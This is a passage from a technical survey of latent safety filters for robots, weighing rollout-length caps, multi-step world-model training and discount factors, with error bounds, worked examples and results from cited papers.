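They also derived a bound on how far a policy's real return can fall below its return in branched rollouts. It depends on two distances between 0 and 1. The first, ε_π, measures how differently the current policy acts from the one that collected the data, and the second, ε_m, measures the model's error in the states that the current policy visits. Both are total variation distances, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. After collecting terms and leaving out a constant factor, the gap is at most

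γᵏ·ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k·ε_m/(1 − γ)

As k grows, the first term shrinks because longer rollouts replace more of the old policy's behaviour with the current policy's, while the second term grows because model errors accumulate. Subtracting the bound at k from the bound at k + 1 shows that one more step improves the bound when γᵏ·ε_π is greater than ε_m. With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m = 0.08, the best length is 23 steps. If ε_m is at least as large as ε_π, the best length is zero, and the algorithm should not use the model.

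An earlier version of the bound always favored a rollout length of zero. The model's error under the new policy was unknown, so Janner and colleagues replaced it with the error on the old data plus 2ε_π, where ε_π bounds the divergence between the old and new policies. That sum can never be smaller than ε_π. They then measured the error directly by training a model on one policy's data and testing it on later policies. The error rose as the policies diverged, but more slowly when the model had more training data. With the measured error, the bound could favor rollouts longer than zero steps.

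"When to Trust Your Model" found that short rollouts worked best in its experiments. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule increased the rollout length from one step to 15 during training, though keeping it at one step preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results even though the model was accurate enough to produce them, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. The schedule rose to 25 steps on two other tasks and stayed at one on the rest. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the paper's algorithm needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance that Soft Actor-Critic, which uses no model, reached in three million.

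Short rollouts also seemed to prevent the policy from exploiting the model's mistakes. Janner and colleagues found that imagined returns tended to be lower than real ones across their tasks. Berger and colleagues found the opposite bias in 50-step rollouts of Dreamer-type models, but the two studies differ in many ways besides rollout length.

This evidence supports short rollouts restarted from recorded data better than it supports any particular cap on their length for a safety filter. Suppose the car's safety policy always turns left in some position where the recorded drives steered at random. The probability of a left turn is then 1 under the safety policy and 1/3 in the recorded drives, so ε_π is 2/3. With ε_m = 0.1 and the γ of 0.9999 that Nakamura and colleagues used, the bound is tightest for rollouts of about 19,000 steps. This length is absurd, and it results partly from treating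 ε_m as the same at every step, however far the rollout has gone from the data. The bound also applies to sums of rewards, not to the lowest margin.

Unlike a latent safety filter, model-based policy optimisation keeps collecting data, so states that the current policy visits soon become starting points for new rollouts. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes the recorded data as determining both where the model is accurate and where rollouts begin. In a latent safety filter, the recordings are fixed before the critic begins to learn, so if the safety policy discovers a useful manoeuvre in imagination, no real observations from that manoeuvre are ever added to the starting points.

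### The published caps

For the simulated car, Nakamura and colleagues stop each imagined rollout after 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds of driving. They say this cap keeps the rollout from drifting too far from the training distribution. Seo and colleagues use 20 steps for their car and 30 for their robot arms. Their replay buffer holds 20,000 transitions for the car, enough for 1,000 full-length rollouts, and 500,000 for the arms, enough for nearly 17,000.

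The earlier comparison with the car's exact safety value shows how well training with a 25-step cap can work. Nakamura and colleagues also report an F1 score for the image-based value and the one learned from true coordinates. This score combines the share of "safe" labels that are correct with the share of safe states that are labeled safe, and its maximum is 1.

| | True coordinates | Images and world model |
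|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Unsafe states judged safe | 5.0% | 1.4% |
| Safe states judged unsafe | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Safe starts kept safe | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The two error rates, calculated from the published shares of correct and incorrect verdicts, differ more than the F1 scores do. The image-based value judged a smaller share of unsafe states safe and raised more false alarms. If drift had produced many false escapes, the share of unsafe states judged safe should have been larger. The safety policy still crashed from ten of the safe starts, compared with four for the policy with true coordinates, so the more cautious value did not lead to a better escape policy.

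Nakamura and colleagues attribute any loss of quality to the world model, since both versions used the same learning software. But the versions also had different margin functions. The version with true coordinates used an exact formula for the obstacle, while the image-based version used a classifier, which would produce the same extra caution if it placed the obstacle's edge slightly too far out. The comparison also includes only one cap on rollout length. It shows that a filter trained with 25-step rollouts can be nearly as good as one trained on the true dynamics, but not that 100-step rollouts would have been worse.

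### How hard the tests are

At one metre per second, 25 steps take the car 1.25 metres through an arena two metres wide. More importantly, a single 25-step rollout can cover everything from the last safe position to the collision, with about ten steps to spare. Just past the point of no return, a car heading for the centre of the obstacle hits it after about ten steps if it goes straight and about 15 if it turns as hard as it can. A car heading off-centre can escape from closer in, so the delay before its crash is no longer than this. The benchmark therefore hardly tests whether bootstrapping can join short rollouts into a long future.

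A cap on rollout length also doesn't keep the imagined car close to the data, because the number of steps since the last recorded observation is only a rough guide to how unfamiliar the imagined state is. The gap between the obstacle and the arena's edge is half a metre at its narrowest, and the car crosses it in ten steps. A car in the middle of this gap and facing outwards leaves the arena after five steps. The other 20 steps of its rollout are in a region with no recordings, because each recorded drive ended at the edge. Seo and colleagues, whose car has the same speed and steering, describe the region outside the arena as highly uncertain for the model. Nothing there can harm the real car, so the exact value is easy to match as long as the model doesn't imagine a new obstacle. In a building, however, the space beyond the recordings could contain a hazard such as a staircase.

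The simulated arm that pulls a green block from between two red ones poses a harder visual problem without a longer horizon. In the unsafe recording described earlier, the blocks had fallen 14 steps after the safety value turned negative, well within a 25-step rollout. Over 50 trials, the latent safety filter reduced the failure rate (the share of trials in which a red block fell) from 36% to 20%. With the filter, the arm lifted the green block in every trial where no red block fell.

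Nakamura and colleagues also tested SQRL, a filter whose critic estimates the risk of failure instead of the lowest margin. At a threshold of 0.1, a red block fell in 28% of trials. A stricter threshold of 0.05 reduced this to 22%, but the arm then failed to finish the task in 70% of trials. Both filters used the same world model and failure classifier, so the comparison suggests that the safety backup is a better way to learn the critic. It doesn't show whether drift affected either filter.

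The experiments with a real arm and a bag of sweets show a different kind of model error. In one, the researchers trained a task policy on demonstrations with a bag they had secretly sealed, so the policy learned to lift the bag by its closed end. With an open bag, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials. With the filter, it spilled them in four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter also prevented spills when the researchers replayed an unsafe motion with Skittles bags of two new colours. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer and hold sweets of a different weight.

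Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar objects, while the dynamics model couldn't predict how a stiffer bag moves. If so, the error was present in the first predicted step. Restarting from real observations stops such an error from compounding but can't correct the prediction, whereas more recordings with stiff bags would.

### What happens beyond the cap

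Because of bootstrapping, a cap on rollout length does not limit how far ahead the safety value looks or the errors that backups pass on. The fixed-point bound is the same for a cap of one step as for a cap of 1,000.

Suppose the car can enter a lane three metres long that ends in a wall. The lane is too narrow for it to turn round, and it can't stop, so it will crash 60 steps after it enters. If there are recordings from all along the lane, 25-step rollouts are enough to show that the entrance is unsafe. Rollouts that start a metre from the wall include the crash, so the states around that point get negative values. Rollouts that start two metres from the wall end among those states, so the states where they start get negative values too. The entrance then gets a negative value in the same way.

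Now suppose all the recordings come from outside the lane. The deepest imagined rollouts begin at the entrance and stop 1.25 metres in. Backing up the last transition of each rollout requires a value for the state it leads to, but no stored transition starts there or deeper, so the critic has not been trained on such states. The critic is a neural network, so it still returns a number, which might be 0.4 if the lane looks like open road. With a margin of 0.5 along the way, the backup gives min{0.5, 0.4} = 0.4, and later updates carry this value back to the entrance. The lane then counts as safe although no rollout has reached its end.

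Raising the cap to 60 would let a rollout reach the wall, provided the model had learned from other lanes how lanes end. Otherwise the model might predict an endless lane or an exit. Long rollouts train the critic on predictions that may be wrong, while short ones make it rely on its own estimates for states it has never trained on. Short rollouts are the better choice when the recordings are dense enough for one rollout to end where others begin, as they are with 2,000 drives in a two-metre arena. This density is hardest to achieve between the point of no return and the failure, because every real recording there ends in a crash or spill.

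Even with dense recordings nearby, a cap on rollout length does not protect against an error that needs only a step or two. In Seo and colleagues' example, the imagined car jumped out of the purple rectangle in a single prediction, which their cap of 20 steps would not prevent.

### Values with a finite horizon

It is easy to confuse a 25-step cap with a safety value that looks only 25 steps ahead. The second is a different function. Let Vₕ(z) be the lowest margin that the system will meet over the next h steps if it acts as safely as it can. Then

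V₀(z) = l(z)

Vₕ(z) = min{ l(z), maxₐ Vₕ₋₁(z′) }

The value with h steps to go depends on the value with h − 1 steps to go, and the value at h = 0 is the margin function l(z). This recursion defines every value without a discount factor. In the infinite-horizon problem, a constant function lower than every margin satisfied the undiscounted backup. It is no longer a solution here because it doesn't equal l(z) at h = 0.

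The finite horizon also limits how much model error the value can collect. Let Dₕ be the largest difference between the h-step value under the model and the h-step value under the real dynamics, with the same margin function for both. At h = 0 the difference is zero. By the same argument as for the fixed-point bound, each further step adds at most L_V·ε, where L_V is now the largest Lipschitz constant among the h-step values. Over H steps this gives

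D_H ≤ H·L_V·ε

With ε = 0.01 and L_V = 1, the bound is 0.25 for 25 steps. The fixed-point bound for the infinite-horizon value was about 100 at γ = 0.9999.

In exchange, a positive verdict covers only those 25 steps. In the lane, the 25-step value stays positive until the car is 25 steps from the wall. By then the car has already driven 1.75 metres past the entrance and can't turn back. Repeating the check at every step doesn't help, since each check covers only the next 25 steps and the crash was already unavoidable at step zero. The horizon has to be longer than the longest delay between a point of no return and the failure that follows. For the car in the arena that delay is about 15 steps, so a 25-step value and an infinite-horizon value would give the same verdicts there, and the benchmark can't distinguish between them.

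Longer horizons bring back the problem of a long chain of backups. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) found this in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, with dynamics that they knew or could simulate. They divide the horizon into windows and train a separate value network for each, starting with the last window, where the value at the final step is the margin. After training each network, they freeze it and use its values as the end condition for the window before. An error in a frozen network would therefore affect every earlier window. To limit this, they run the learned policy through each window before freezing its network, and correct the network towards the smaller of the lowest margin along the way and the frozen value at the end. They give extra weight to states that the network had classified as safe but that proved unsafe in the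 simulated run.

In one of their tests, two cars on a narrow road must pass each other and a stranded vehicle. They split the eight-second horizon of 160 steps into 16 windows of ten steps each. Both cars reached their goals safely in 99.7% of runs. The success rate was 66% without the correction before freezing, and 9% with one network for the whole horizon.

The same test offers some evidence that the number of backups matters in itself. Feng and colleagues kept the horizon at eight seconds and varied the step length. Halving the step to 0.025 seconds doubled the number of backups to 320, and success fell to 82%. They attribute the fall partly to errors that bootstrapping carries from window to window, although shorter steps also made it harder for their method to distinguish good actions from bad ones. Between 0.05 and 0.15 seconds, success varied from 93% to almost 100% without a clear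 trend. At 0.3 seconds, the steps were too coarse and success dropped to 79%. The training used the cars' exact equations of motion, so none of this error came from a learned world model. A filter trained in imagination would also have the model's errors.

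## The case for training the world model over many steps

Capping rollout length limits how long the critic depends on a faulty model, but it doesn't improve the model. Another approach is to train the world model to stay accurate over the 16 to 30 steps used in the filter's training. The argument is that a model's training should resemble its later use, so if the critic learns from rollouts in which the model runs on its own predictions, the model should learn from such rollouts too.

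### What one-step training leaves out

Many world models, including DINO-WM, learn by teacher forcing. During training, the model makes every prediction from real observations, and each prediction is used only to compute the loss against the real next latent. Training is fast because no prediction depends on another, so many can be computed at once.

In an imagined rollout, the second prediction starts from the first, which is slightly wrong. Teacher forcing never gives the model its own output as input, so training does not determine whether the model will shrink, preserve or enlarge the error. This mismatch between training and use is known as exposure bias.

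Dreamer-type models have the same gap, although they train on long recorded sequences. Suppose a recorded drive contains 64 images. At every step the encoder corrects the prior with the current image, and the next prior starts from the resulting posterior. The loss therefore contains 63 one-step comparisons between prior and posterior, one for each transition. It never includes a prior two or more predictions beyond the latest image the model has seen, yet nearly all the latents in an imagined rollout are that far from an image. *Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) also counts Dreamer among the designs that researchers usually train with teacher forcing.

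A loss that sums errors over several steps can still be a one-step loss. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) trains a transformer to output three consecutive latents and sums their errors. However, the transformer also receives the real latents from the same period, and each output can use all of them up to the step before it, so each output is a one-step prediction.

### A loss over K steps

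A true multi-step loss starts from one recorded latent, ẑₜ = zₜ, and then lets the model run on its own output for K steps with the recorded actions:

ẑₜ₊ₖ = f(ẑₜ₊ₖ₋₁, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁) for k = 1, 2, …, K

loss = (1/K) · sum over k of αᵏ ‖ẑₜ₊ₖ − zₜ₊ₖ‖²

The factor α is at most 1 and can give later steps less weight. Training with K = 1 and α = 1 is teacher forcing.

Suppose the latent is one number, the car's position on a straight road, and in a recording the car moves from 0 to 1 to 2. Three models all predict 1.1 from position 0. From position 1, models A and C predict 2.1 and model B predicts 1.9. Every one-step error has magnitude 0.1, so a one-step loss can't distinguish between the models. The two-step loss, with α = 1, also depends on what each model predicts from 1.1, a position that does not occur in the recording.

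| Model | Prediction from 1 | Prediction from 1.1 | One-step loss | Two-step loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| B | 1.9 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| C | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.505 |

The error after two steps has two parts:

f(1.1) − 2 = [f(1.1) − f(1)] + [f(1) − 2]

The last bracket is an ordinary one-step error. The first is the change in the model's prediction caused by its earlier error, which a one-step loss leaves out. In model A, both are 0.1, so they add up to 0.2. In model B, they are 0.08 and −0.1, so they almost cancel. In model C, the first error of 0.1 grows to 0.9. The two-step loss penalises a large amplification factor L in the growth bound, as well as errors that push in the same direction at successive steps.

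The example also shows a drawback of training over many steps. The recorded car was at 2 after two steps, so the two-step loss favours a prediction of 2 from position 1.1. But a real car at 1.1 would also move forward by one and reach 2.1. The model can thus reduce its loss by learning to slide back towards the recorded path, which no real car does. This conflict disappears if the first prediction becomes exact. Recordings that pass through 1.1 also counteract the slide, but nothing counteracts it where recordings are sparse. If most recordings are safe, a learned slide towards recorded behaviour could create a false escape like the one in Seo and colleagues' example, where the imagined car jumped out of the rectangle.

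### Earlier forms of the idea

Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, treated this pull towards the recording as an advantage. Hallucinated Replay, which Talvitie proposed in 2014, trains the model with one of its own predictions as the input and the real next observation as the target. In the example, it would add the training pair "from 1.1, predict 2". Talvitie argued that a model often can't represent the true dynamics exactly, so it will make errors however it is trained and should learn to recover from them. Talvitie also proved an error bound that relates the agent's performance more closely to this ability to self-correct than to one-step error. The performance guarantees for the resulting algorithm cover only deterministic environments.

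*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) introduced latent overshooting along with PlaNet, the predecessor of Dreamer. Starting from the posterior latent at step 10 of a recording, for example, the model predicts a prior for step 11, and the usual penalty compares that prior with the posterior for step 11. With latent overshooting, the model continues to steps 12, 13 and beyond without new images, and the penalty also compares each of these priors with the posterior for its step. One-step and multi-step predictions of the same latent should agree on average over the data, and the extra terms push them towards agreement.

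The posterior for step 13 uses the image from step 13, so it contains information that a prediction from step 10 can't have. PlaNet therefore blocks the gradient of the longer comparisons from reaching the posterior, so these comparisons change only the predictions. Without this block, the encoder could reduce the loss by leaving out whatever is hard to predict several steps ahead, which in a safety filter might be the failure itself.

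*Learning Powerful Policies by Using Consistent Dynamics Model* (Sodhani, Goyal and colleagues, 2019) compared whole sequences instead of individual latents. A recurrent network condensed the imagined sequence into one vector and the real sequence into another, and the loss was the distance between the two. The model then had to match the general course of events but not every state. Sodhani and colleagues report better performance on all seven of their simulated control problems and all four of their Atari games. Their loss also changed the policy directly, so a more accurate model may not explain the whole improvement.

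### A walking robot

*Robotic World Model* compares one-step and multi-step training most directly. Its model predicts sensor readings rather than a latent state learned from images. For ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, the readings are 45 numbers: the velocity and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, and the position, speed and torque of each of 12 joints. The model receives 32 recorded steps and predicts the next eight (0.16 seconds at 50 steps a second), feeding each prediction back in as input. The loss has the K-step form above with K = 8 and α = 1, plus a term for predicted contacts at the robot's knees and feet.

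Li and colleagues trained the same recurrent network with teacher forcing and with this loss, then compared long rollouts on manipulation and walking tasks. The network that had learned from its own predictions was more accurate in every environment. They also tested a recurrent state-space model like Dreamer's. It was less accurate with teacher forcing, but about as accurate as their own network once it was also trained over eight steps, which suggests that the training method mattered more than the choice between these two designs. Design still mattered, since a plain feed-forward network trained over the same eight steps accumulated error much faster.

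Li and colleagues also varied the number of steps. A longer history reduced the error up to a point, after which it made little difference. Training on more predicted steps kept improving long rollouts but took longer, because each step has to wait for the one before. One-step training was the fastest but produced poor rollouts. They chose eight steps as a compromise.

After this training, the model generated 100-step rollouts, more than twelve times as long as those it was trained on. A walking policy that learned from these rollouts worked on the real ANYmal D without further training, and its score for following velocity commands was 0.90, the same as for a policy trained in a conventional simulator. The method also produced a working policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid.

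A policy can still exploit the model despite these results. Early in policy training, the predicted rewards were higher than the real ones because the policy had found small errors in the model. Li and colleagues also let the model and the policy continue learning together in a simulated environment that stood in for the real robot. The policy exploited the model's remaining errors and failed more than 20 times on average, which was one reason they kept this stage off the real robot. A safety policy searches for high values in the same way, so it could find similar errors.

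### A quadrotor

*SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a latent model of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, to predict 20 steps ahead, or one second of flight. The model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the latents of future observations without reconstructing the observations. An encoder condenses the drone's recent states into a latent, and a small recurrent network repeatedly predicts the next latent from the previous one and the motor forces. The loss is the average squared distance between the 20 predicted latents and the encodings of the real future states. The encoder could reduce this loss to zero by giving every state the same latent, so a second term keeps the latents spread out.

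Rao and colleagues measure compounding by dividing a model's rollout error at step k by its error at the same step when it receives real inputs throughout. They call the result the compounding ratio. At step 60, three times the length of the training rollouts, this ratio was about 1.4 for SkyJEPA and 2.4 for a baseline that predicts the drone's physical state directly and uses each prediction as its next input.

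A model can have a low ratio and still be inaccurate. A model with errors of 1.0 on real inputs and 1.4 in a rollout has a lower ratio than one with errors of 0.1 and 0.24. Rao and colleagues therefore also report an error rate, the average increase in error per step. Around step 30 it was 0.06 for SkyJEPA and 0.14 for the baseline, and by the end it was 0.11 and 0.23. SkyJEPA had the higher compounding ratio in the first ten steps, but both models' errors were small then.

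The advantage carried over to real flights, although the model had trained only in simulation. A 1.3-kilogram quadrotor flew five courses five times each, with a planner that used the model to compare 512 candidate action sequences. The average position error was 0.24 metres on a circle, compared with 0.39 metres for the same planner with the baseline model. On the fastest course, flown at up to 7.2 metres per second, the errors were 0.45 and 0.61 metres. With a 300-gram payload, the errors on the circle were 0.46 and 0.62 metres.

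The multi-step loss explains at most part of SkyJEPA's improvement over the baseline. Most of it came from the decoder, which turns latents back into positions and angles and only corrects a simple physical calculation of the drone's motion. In simulated rollouts, the average position error was 8.80 metres for the baseline, 5.56 for SkyJEPA's latents with an ordinary decoder, and 1.43 with the physics-based one. Rao and colleagues attribute the lower compounding to prediction in latent space, but the multi-step loss could be part of the cause. They didn't vary the length of the training rollouts, and they don't specify which loss trained the baseline in their experiments.

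Prediction was also easier for both robots than for most latent safety filters. The robots' models received joint angles or position estimates, whereas a filter's model has to locate the obstacle or the spilled sweets in an image.

### Long gradients

Multi-step training takes more time and memory because the program has to compute K predictions in sequence and store them all until it has adjusted the weights. Li and colleagues found that training transformers this way exceeded their graphics processor's memory. The problem would be serious for a filter like the one Nakamura and colleagues used on a real robot arm. Its transformer predicts 98,304 numbers per camera image, compared with 45 for ANYmal D.

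Training can also become unstable. An early prediction affects the error at step K through every prediction in between, and each of these multiplies the effect by the model's sensitivity to its input. If the factor is 1.5 each time, a change in the first prediction grows about 2,200-fold by the twentieth, and the last steps dominate the training signal. If the factor is 0.5, about two millionths of the change remains, so errors at the last steps provide almost no signal for improving the early predictions.

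Results from the two robots suggest that these drawbacks are manageable for small models. Training over eight steps was enough to produce useful rollouts of 100 steps, and it took about 50 minutes. SkyJEPA, which has only about 9,000 weights, was trained over 20 steps with a limit on the size of the gradient. Another option is to treat earlier predictions as fixed inputs, as Hallucinated Replay does, so that the gradient passes through only one step. The model then learns to recover from a mistake, but the later error no longer helps correct the prediction that caused it. The extra computation happens only in training, so the filter runs as fast as before.

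### Averages and rare failures

A more serious objection for a safety filter is that squared error favours predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a robot arm pushes a cup towards the edge of a table. In recordings that look the same at the start, the cup stays on the table 95 times out of 100 and falls five times. Let the latent be 1 for a cup on the table and −1 for a fallen one. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. No real cup is ever in this state, but 0.9 is so close to 1 that the margin function will probably score the imagined future as safe and miss the possible fall.

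One-step training has the same weakness, but it comes up less often. One step before the fall, the cup is already tipping, so the real latent shows which outcome is coming, but eight steps before, it may not. A loss over more steps therefore includes more predictions for which the average of the possible outcomes is the best prediction.

Squared error can also weaken the predicted effect of the robot's actions, as Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, show. They start several action sequences from the same state and separate the error in the average outcome from the error in how far each outcome differs from that average. Let g be the size of the predicted differences relative to the real ones, and let c be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. The squared error in the differences, as a share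 of their real squared size, is

1 + g² − 2gc = (1 − c²) + (g − c)²

If c is positive, this is lowest when g = c. With c = 0.6, a model that predicts differences of the correct size has an error of 0.8, and one that shrinks them to 60% has an error of 0.64. A model that predicts the effect of steering inaccurately can therefore reduce its loss by predicting a smaller effect. The critic would then receive more similar predictions for the turn that avoids an obstacle and the action that hits it. In one experiment, Min and colleagues lowered the total error over long rollouts, but the relative error in these differences rose.

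The usual reply is that the model should predict a probability distribution and sample each next latent from it, so that some imagined rollouts can include the fall and others can leave it out. Latent overshooting suits such models because it compares distributions, whereas a squared loss on sampled rollouts penalises an imagined fall whenever the recording happens to show the cup still standing. Even with a good distribution, the safety backup could average out the fall, as the standard filter averaged out random pushes in Seo and Bajcsy's experiment.

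Giving failures more weight in training is a cruder remedy. If the five falls were weighted 20 times as heavily, the best prediction for the cup would be just below zero instead of 0.9. The filter would then probably reject all 100 pushes, including the 95 harmless ones.

### Prediction error and control

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) questions whether accuracy on recorded data, over one step or many, is the right goal. It considers a planner that compares candidate action sequences and carries out the one with the lowest predicted cost. If the predicted and real costs differ by at most G for every candidate, the chosen sequence's real cost exceeds the best one's by at most 2G, because the chosen sequence may cost up to G more than predicted and the best one up to G less.

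G is the largest error over all the candidates, including those that lead far from anything in the recordings. Developers usually measure the average error on held-out recordings, which can be zero even when G is enormous. Only some of these errors do harm. If a good plan looks bad, the planner may still find another good one, but it tends to choose a bad plan that looks good. You et al. call such a plan a hole, and a false escape in a safety value is the same kind of error.

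The experiments used Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, and TwoRoom, a navigation task. On Push-T, three models with nearly the same held-out error succeeded in 78%, 84% and 92% of trials. Across all runs, the rank correlation between held-out error and success was 0.024, so held-out error barely predicted success. A score that measured how well rollouts matched reality in the states the planner could reach had a correlation of 0.62 with success. Choosing models by this score still worked no better than choosing them by their success rate.

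Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, found a similar pattern as they trained a model. The first pass through the data reduced one-step error by 32% and raised planning success by 4.4 percentage points. Over the next fifteen checkpoints, the error fell by a further 15% but was almost uncorrelated with planning success (−0.010). Min and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a JEPA-type model was trained without the term that keeps its latents apart. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but success fell on every task, because latents that are all alike are easy to predict and useless for planning.

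Low one-step error thus does not reliably indicate good control, which is part of the case for multi-step training. Low multi-step error on recorded data may not either, so it is better to test whether multi-step training improves control. You and colleagues trained three models with each loss, using recorded segments of six steps. On TwoRoom, average success was 88.0% with the one-step loss and 88.7% with the multi-step loss. On Push-T, it was 84.7% and 91.3%, respectively. One weak model accounts for part of the Push-T difference, and You and colleagues say more runs are needed to confirm it. Their theory implies that multi-step training leaves success unchanged because it corrects errors only near the recorded data, so a confirmed gain would count against that part of the theory. The one-step error was almost the same under both losses, which is encouraging for a safety filter that predicts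 only one step at run time.

*Progress-JEPA* (2026) reports a larger effect on the same task. Removing the loss that keeps long rollouts consistent with the data lowered success from 85.3% to 60.0% for a planner that ranks plans by latent distance to the goal. That comparison used fixed checkpoints of a model with several interacting losses, so the drop may differ in size for other models. Min and colleagues tested refinements of the loss in 72 training runs over four tasks. Some refinements improved the predicted effects of actions, but none produced a confirmed gain in task success over ordinary squared error with the same amount of training.

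Every multi-step loss compares a rollout with a recording of what happened after the same actions, so it can train the model only on action sequences that someone has recorded. The actions in Nakamura and colleagues' car data are random steering, so a 20-step loss would train the model on 20 steps of weaving, not on the long evasive turns that the safety policy later takes in imagined rollouts. Multi-step training would help with those turns only if what the model learned from weaving also applied to them. Recording the safety policy's own manoeuvres would address the problem more directly, but it would require more time on the robot and perhaps cause some real failures.

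### Multi-step models in safety filters

A literature search found no latent safety filter whose world model was trained on its own multi-step predictions, although the search did not cover the training loss of every published filter. The closest match is the model in *Robotic World Model*, which also learns to predict when the robot's body will hit the ground. An imagined rollout ends when the model predicts this, so the walking policy learns to avoid it. But the policy maximises a sum of rewards, and no safety value or filter checks its actions.

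A filter also needs a latent state that contains the hazard, and a loss on predicted latents doesn't guarantee this. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, trained a model to predict the next latent for a ball that rolls through a maze with one movable block. They then built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other. The camera images showed the block, but the encoder had left it out of the latents, and a filter that used those latents separated none of the pairs. Adding safety labels to the model's training raised this to only 10%. A separate encoder that learned from the labels alone reached 86%.

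Longer training rollouts might have made the block harder for the model to ignore, since more of them would include a collision with it. They might also have made no difference, because a model that predicts latents without reconstructing images can reduce its error by ignoring the block at any rollout length. Testing this would require training two world models on the same recordings, one over a single step and one over about 20, and learning a safety value from each with the same margin labels and imagination cap. Nakamura and colleagues' car would suit this test because its exact safety value is known, so researchers could count the unsafe states that each learned value misclassifies as safe.

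## The case for discounting the distant future

Even after training over many steps, a world model predicts the next step better than the thirtieth. The argument for discounting is that the safety value should therefore depend less on events further in the future. The safety backup already needs a discount factor γ below 1 to converge, and choosing a smaller one takes no extra computation.

Suppose the critic's value is wrong by 0.5 at a state k steps ahead. Each backup between that state and the present multiplies the error by at most γ, so the present value is wrong by at most 0.5γᵏ. Seo and colleagues cap imagination at 30 steps for their robot arms. If γ is 0.85, an error of 0.5 at that distance changes the present value by less than 0.005.

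A smaller γ can also make the value less steep, as the earlier bound on its Lipschitz constant showed. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a related discounted value. That value is never steeper than the margin function if the discount rate is at least the rate at which the dynamics can drive nearby states apart.

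However, the discount applies to correct predictions as well as mistaken ones, so real failures in the distance lose weight too.

### The chance that the episode continues

Hsu and colleagues also read γ in the discounted backup as the probability that the episode continues:

V(z) = (1 − γ) l(z) + γ min{ l(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

For a world model, one could treat 1 − γ as the chance that the imagined future stops being a useful prediction at the next step, which would justify ignoring everything after that point. But an episode that ends before a failure counts as safe, so this reasoning assumes that the unknown future is safe.

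Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) prove in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* that the interpretation is exact when the safety signal is either 1 (safe) or 0 (failed). Their discounted value equals the probability that no failure occurs before an episode of random length ends. If the signal is 1 or −1 instead, the value is twice that probability, minus 1. A positive value then means that the episode is more likely than not to end before a failure, which is a much weaker claim than that the robot can avoid failure.

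With graded margins, the obvious guess is that the value equals the expected lowest margin up to the random end of the episode. Let mₜ be the running minimum, the lowest margin from step 0 to step t. For a fixed sequence of states, the expected lowest margin is a geometric average of these minima:

G(z₀) = (1 − γ)(m₀ + γm₁ + γ²m₂ + …)

The discounted safety value can be higher than this expected lowest margin, and can even have the opposite sign. Take γ = 0.5 and a path whose margins are 0.2, then 1, then −1 from there on. The episode ends within the first two steps with probability 0.75, giving a lowest margin of 0.2, and otherwise the lowest margin is −1. The average is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.1. The backup gives the last state a value of −1, the middle one 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and the first 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × min{0.2, 0} = 0.1.

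They differ because the backup averages before it takes the minimum. The good margin of 1 in the middle state partly offsets the coming crash, even though it can't raise the lowest margin of a path that has already been at 0.2.

Jensen's inequality shows that the difference always goes this way. For a concave function, the average output is at most the output for the average input, and taking the minimum with a fixed number is a concave function. Let X be the lowest margin from the next state to the random end, so that its expected value is G(z₁). Then

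G(z₀) = (1 − γ) l(z₀) + γ E[min{ l(z₀), X }] ≤ (1 − γ) l(z₀) + γ min{ l(z₀), G(z₁) }

The right-hand side is the discounted backup applied to G. A higher value for the next state never lowers the result of a backup, so repeating the backup can only raise the estimate further as it converges to V. Therefore V(z₀) ≥ G(z₀).

Every running minimum is at least as high as the lowest margin on the whole path, so neither G nor V is ever below the undiscounted safety value. This is true for every policy, so it also holds when the robot chooses its actions. An exact discounted safety value can therefore be too optimistic but never too pessimistic.

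### How a delayed failure becomes safe

The size of this bias is easiest to calculate for a doomed state, meaning one from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose the margin is 1 until the robot fails n steps later, when it becomes −1. The failed state has a value of −1. One step earlier the value is (1 − γ) − γ = 1 − 2γ, and each further step back multiplies the distance from 1 by γ. After n steps,

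V = 1 − 2γⁿ

The correct value is −1 for every n, but this expression becomes positive once γⁿ falls below one half, which happens when n exceeds ln 2/(−ln γ). The table converts these limits to time at 15 steps a second, the rate at which Nakamura and colleagues ran their real robot arm. The last column gives γ³⁰, the largest share of an error 30 steps ahead that can carry over to the current value.

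| γ | Doomed state counts as safe if failure is further than | Time at 15 Hz | Weight at 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | about 4 steps | 0.28 seconds | 0.8% |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 4.6 seconds | 74% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 7.7 minutes | 99.7% |

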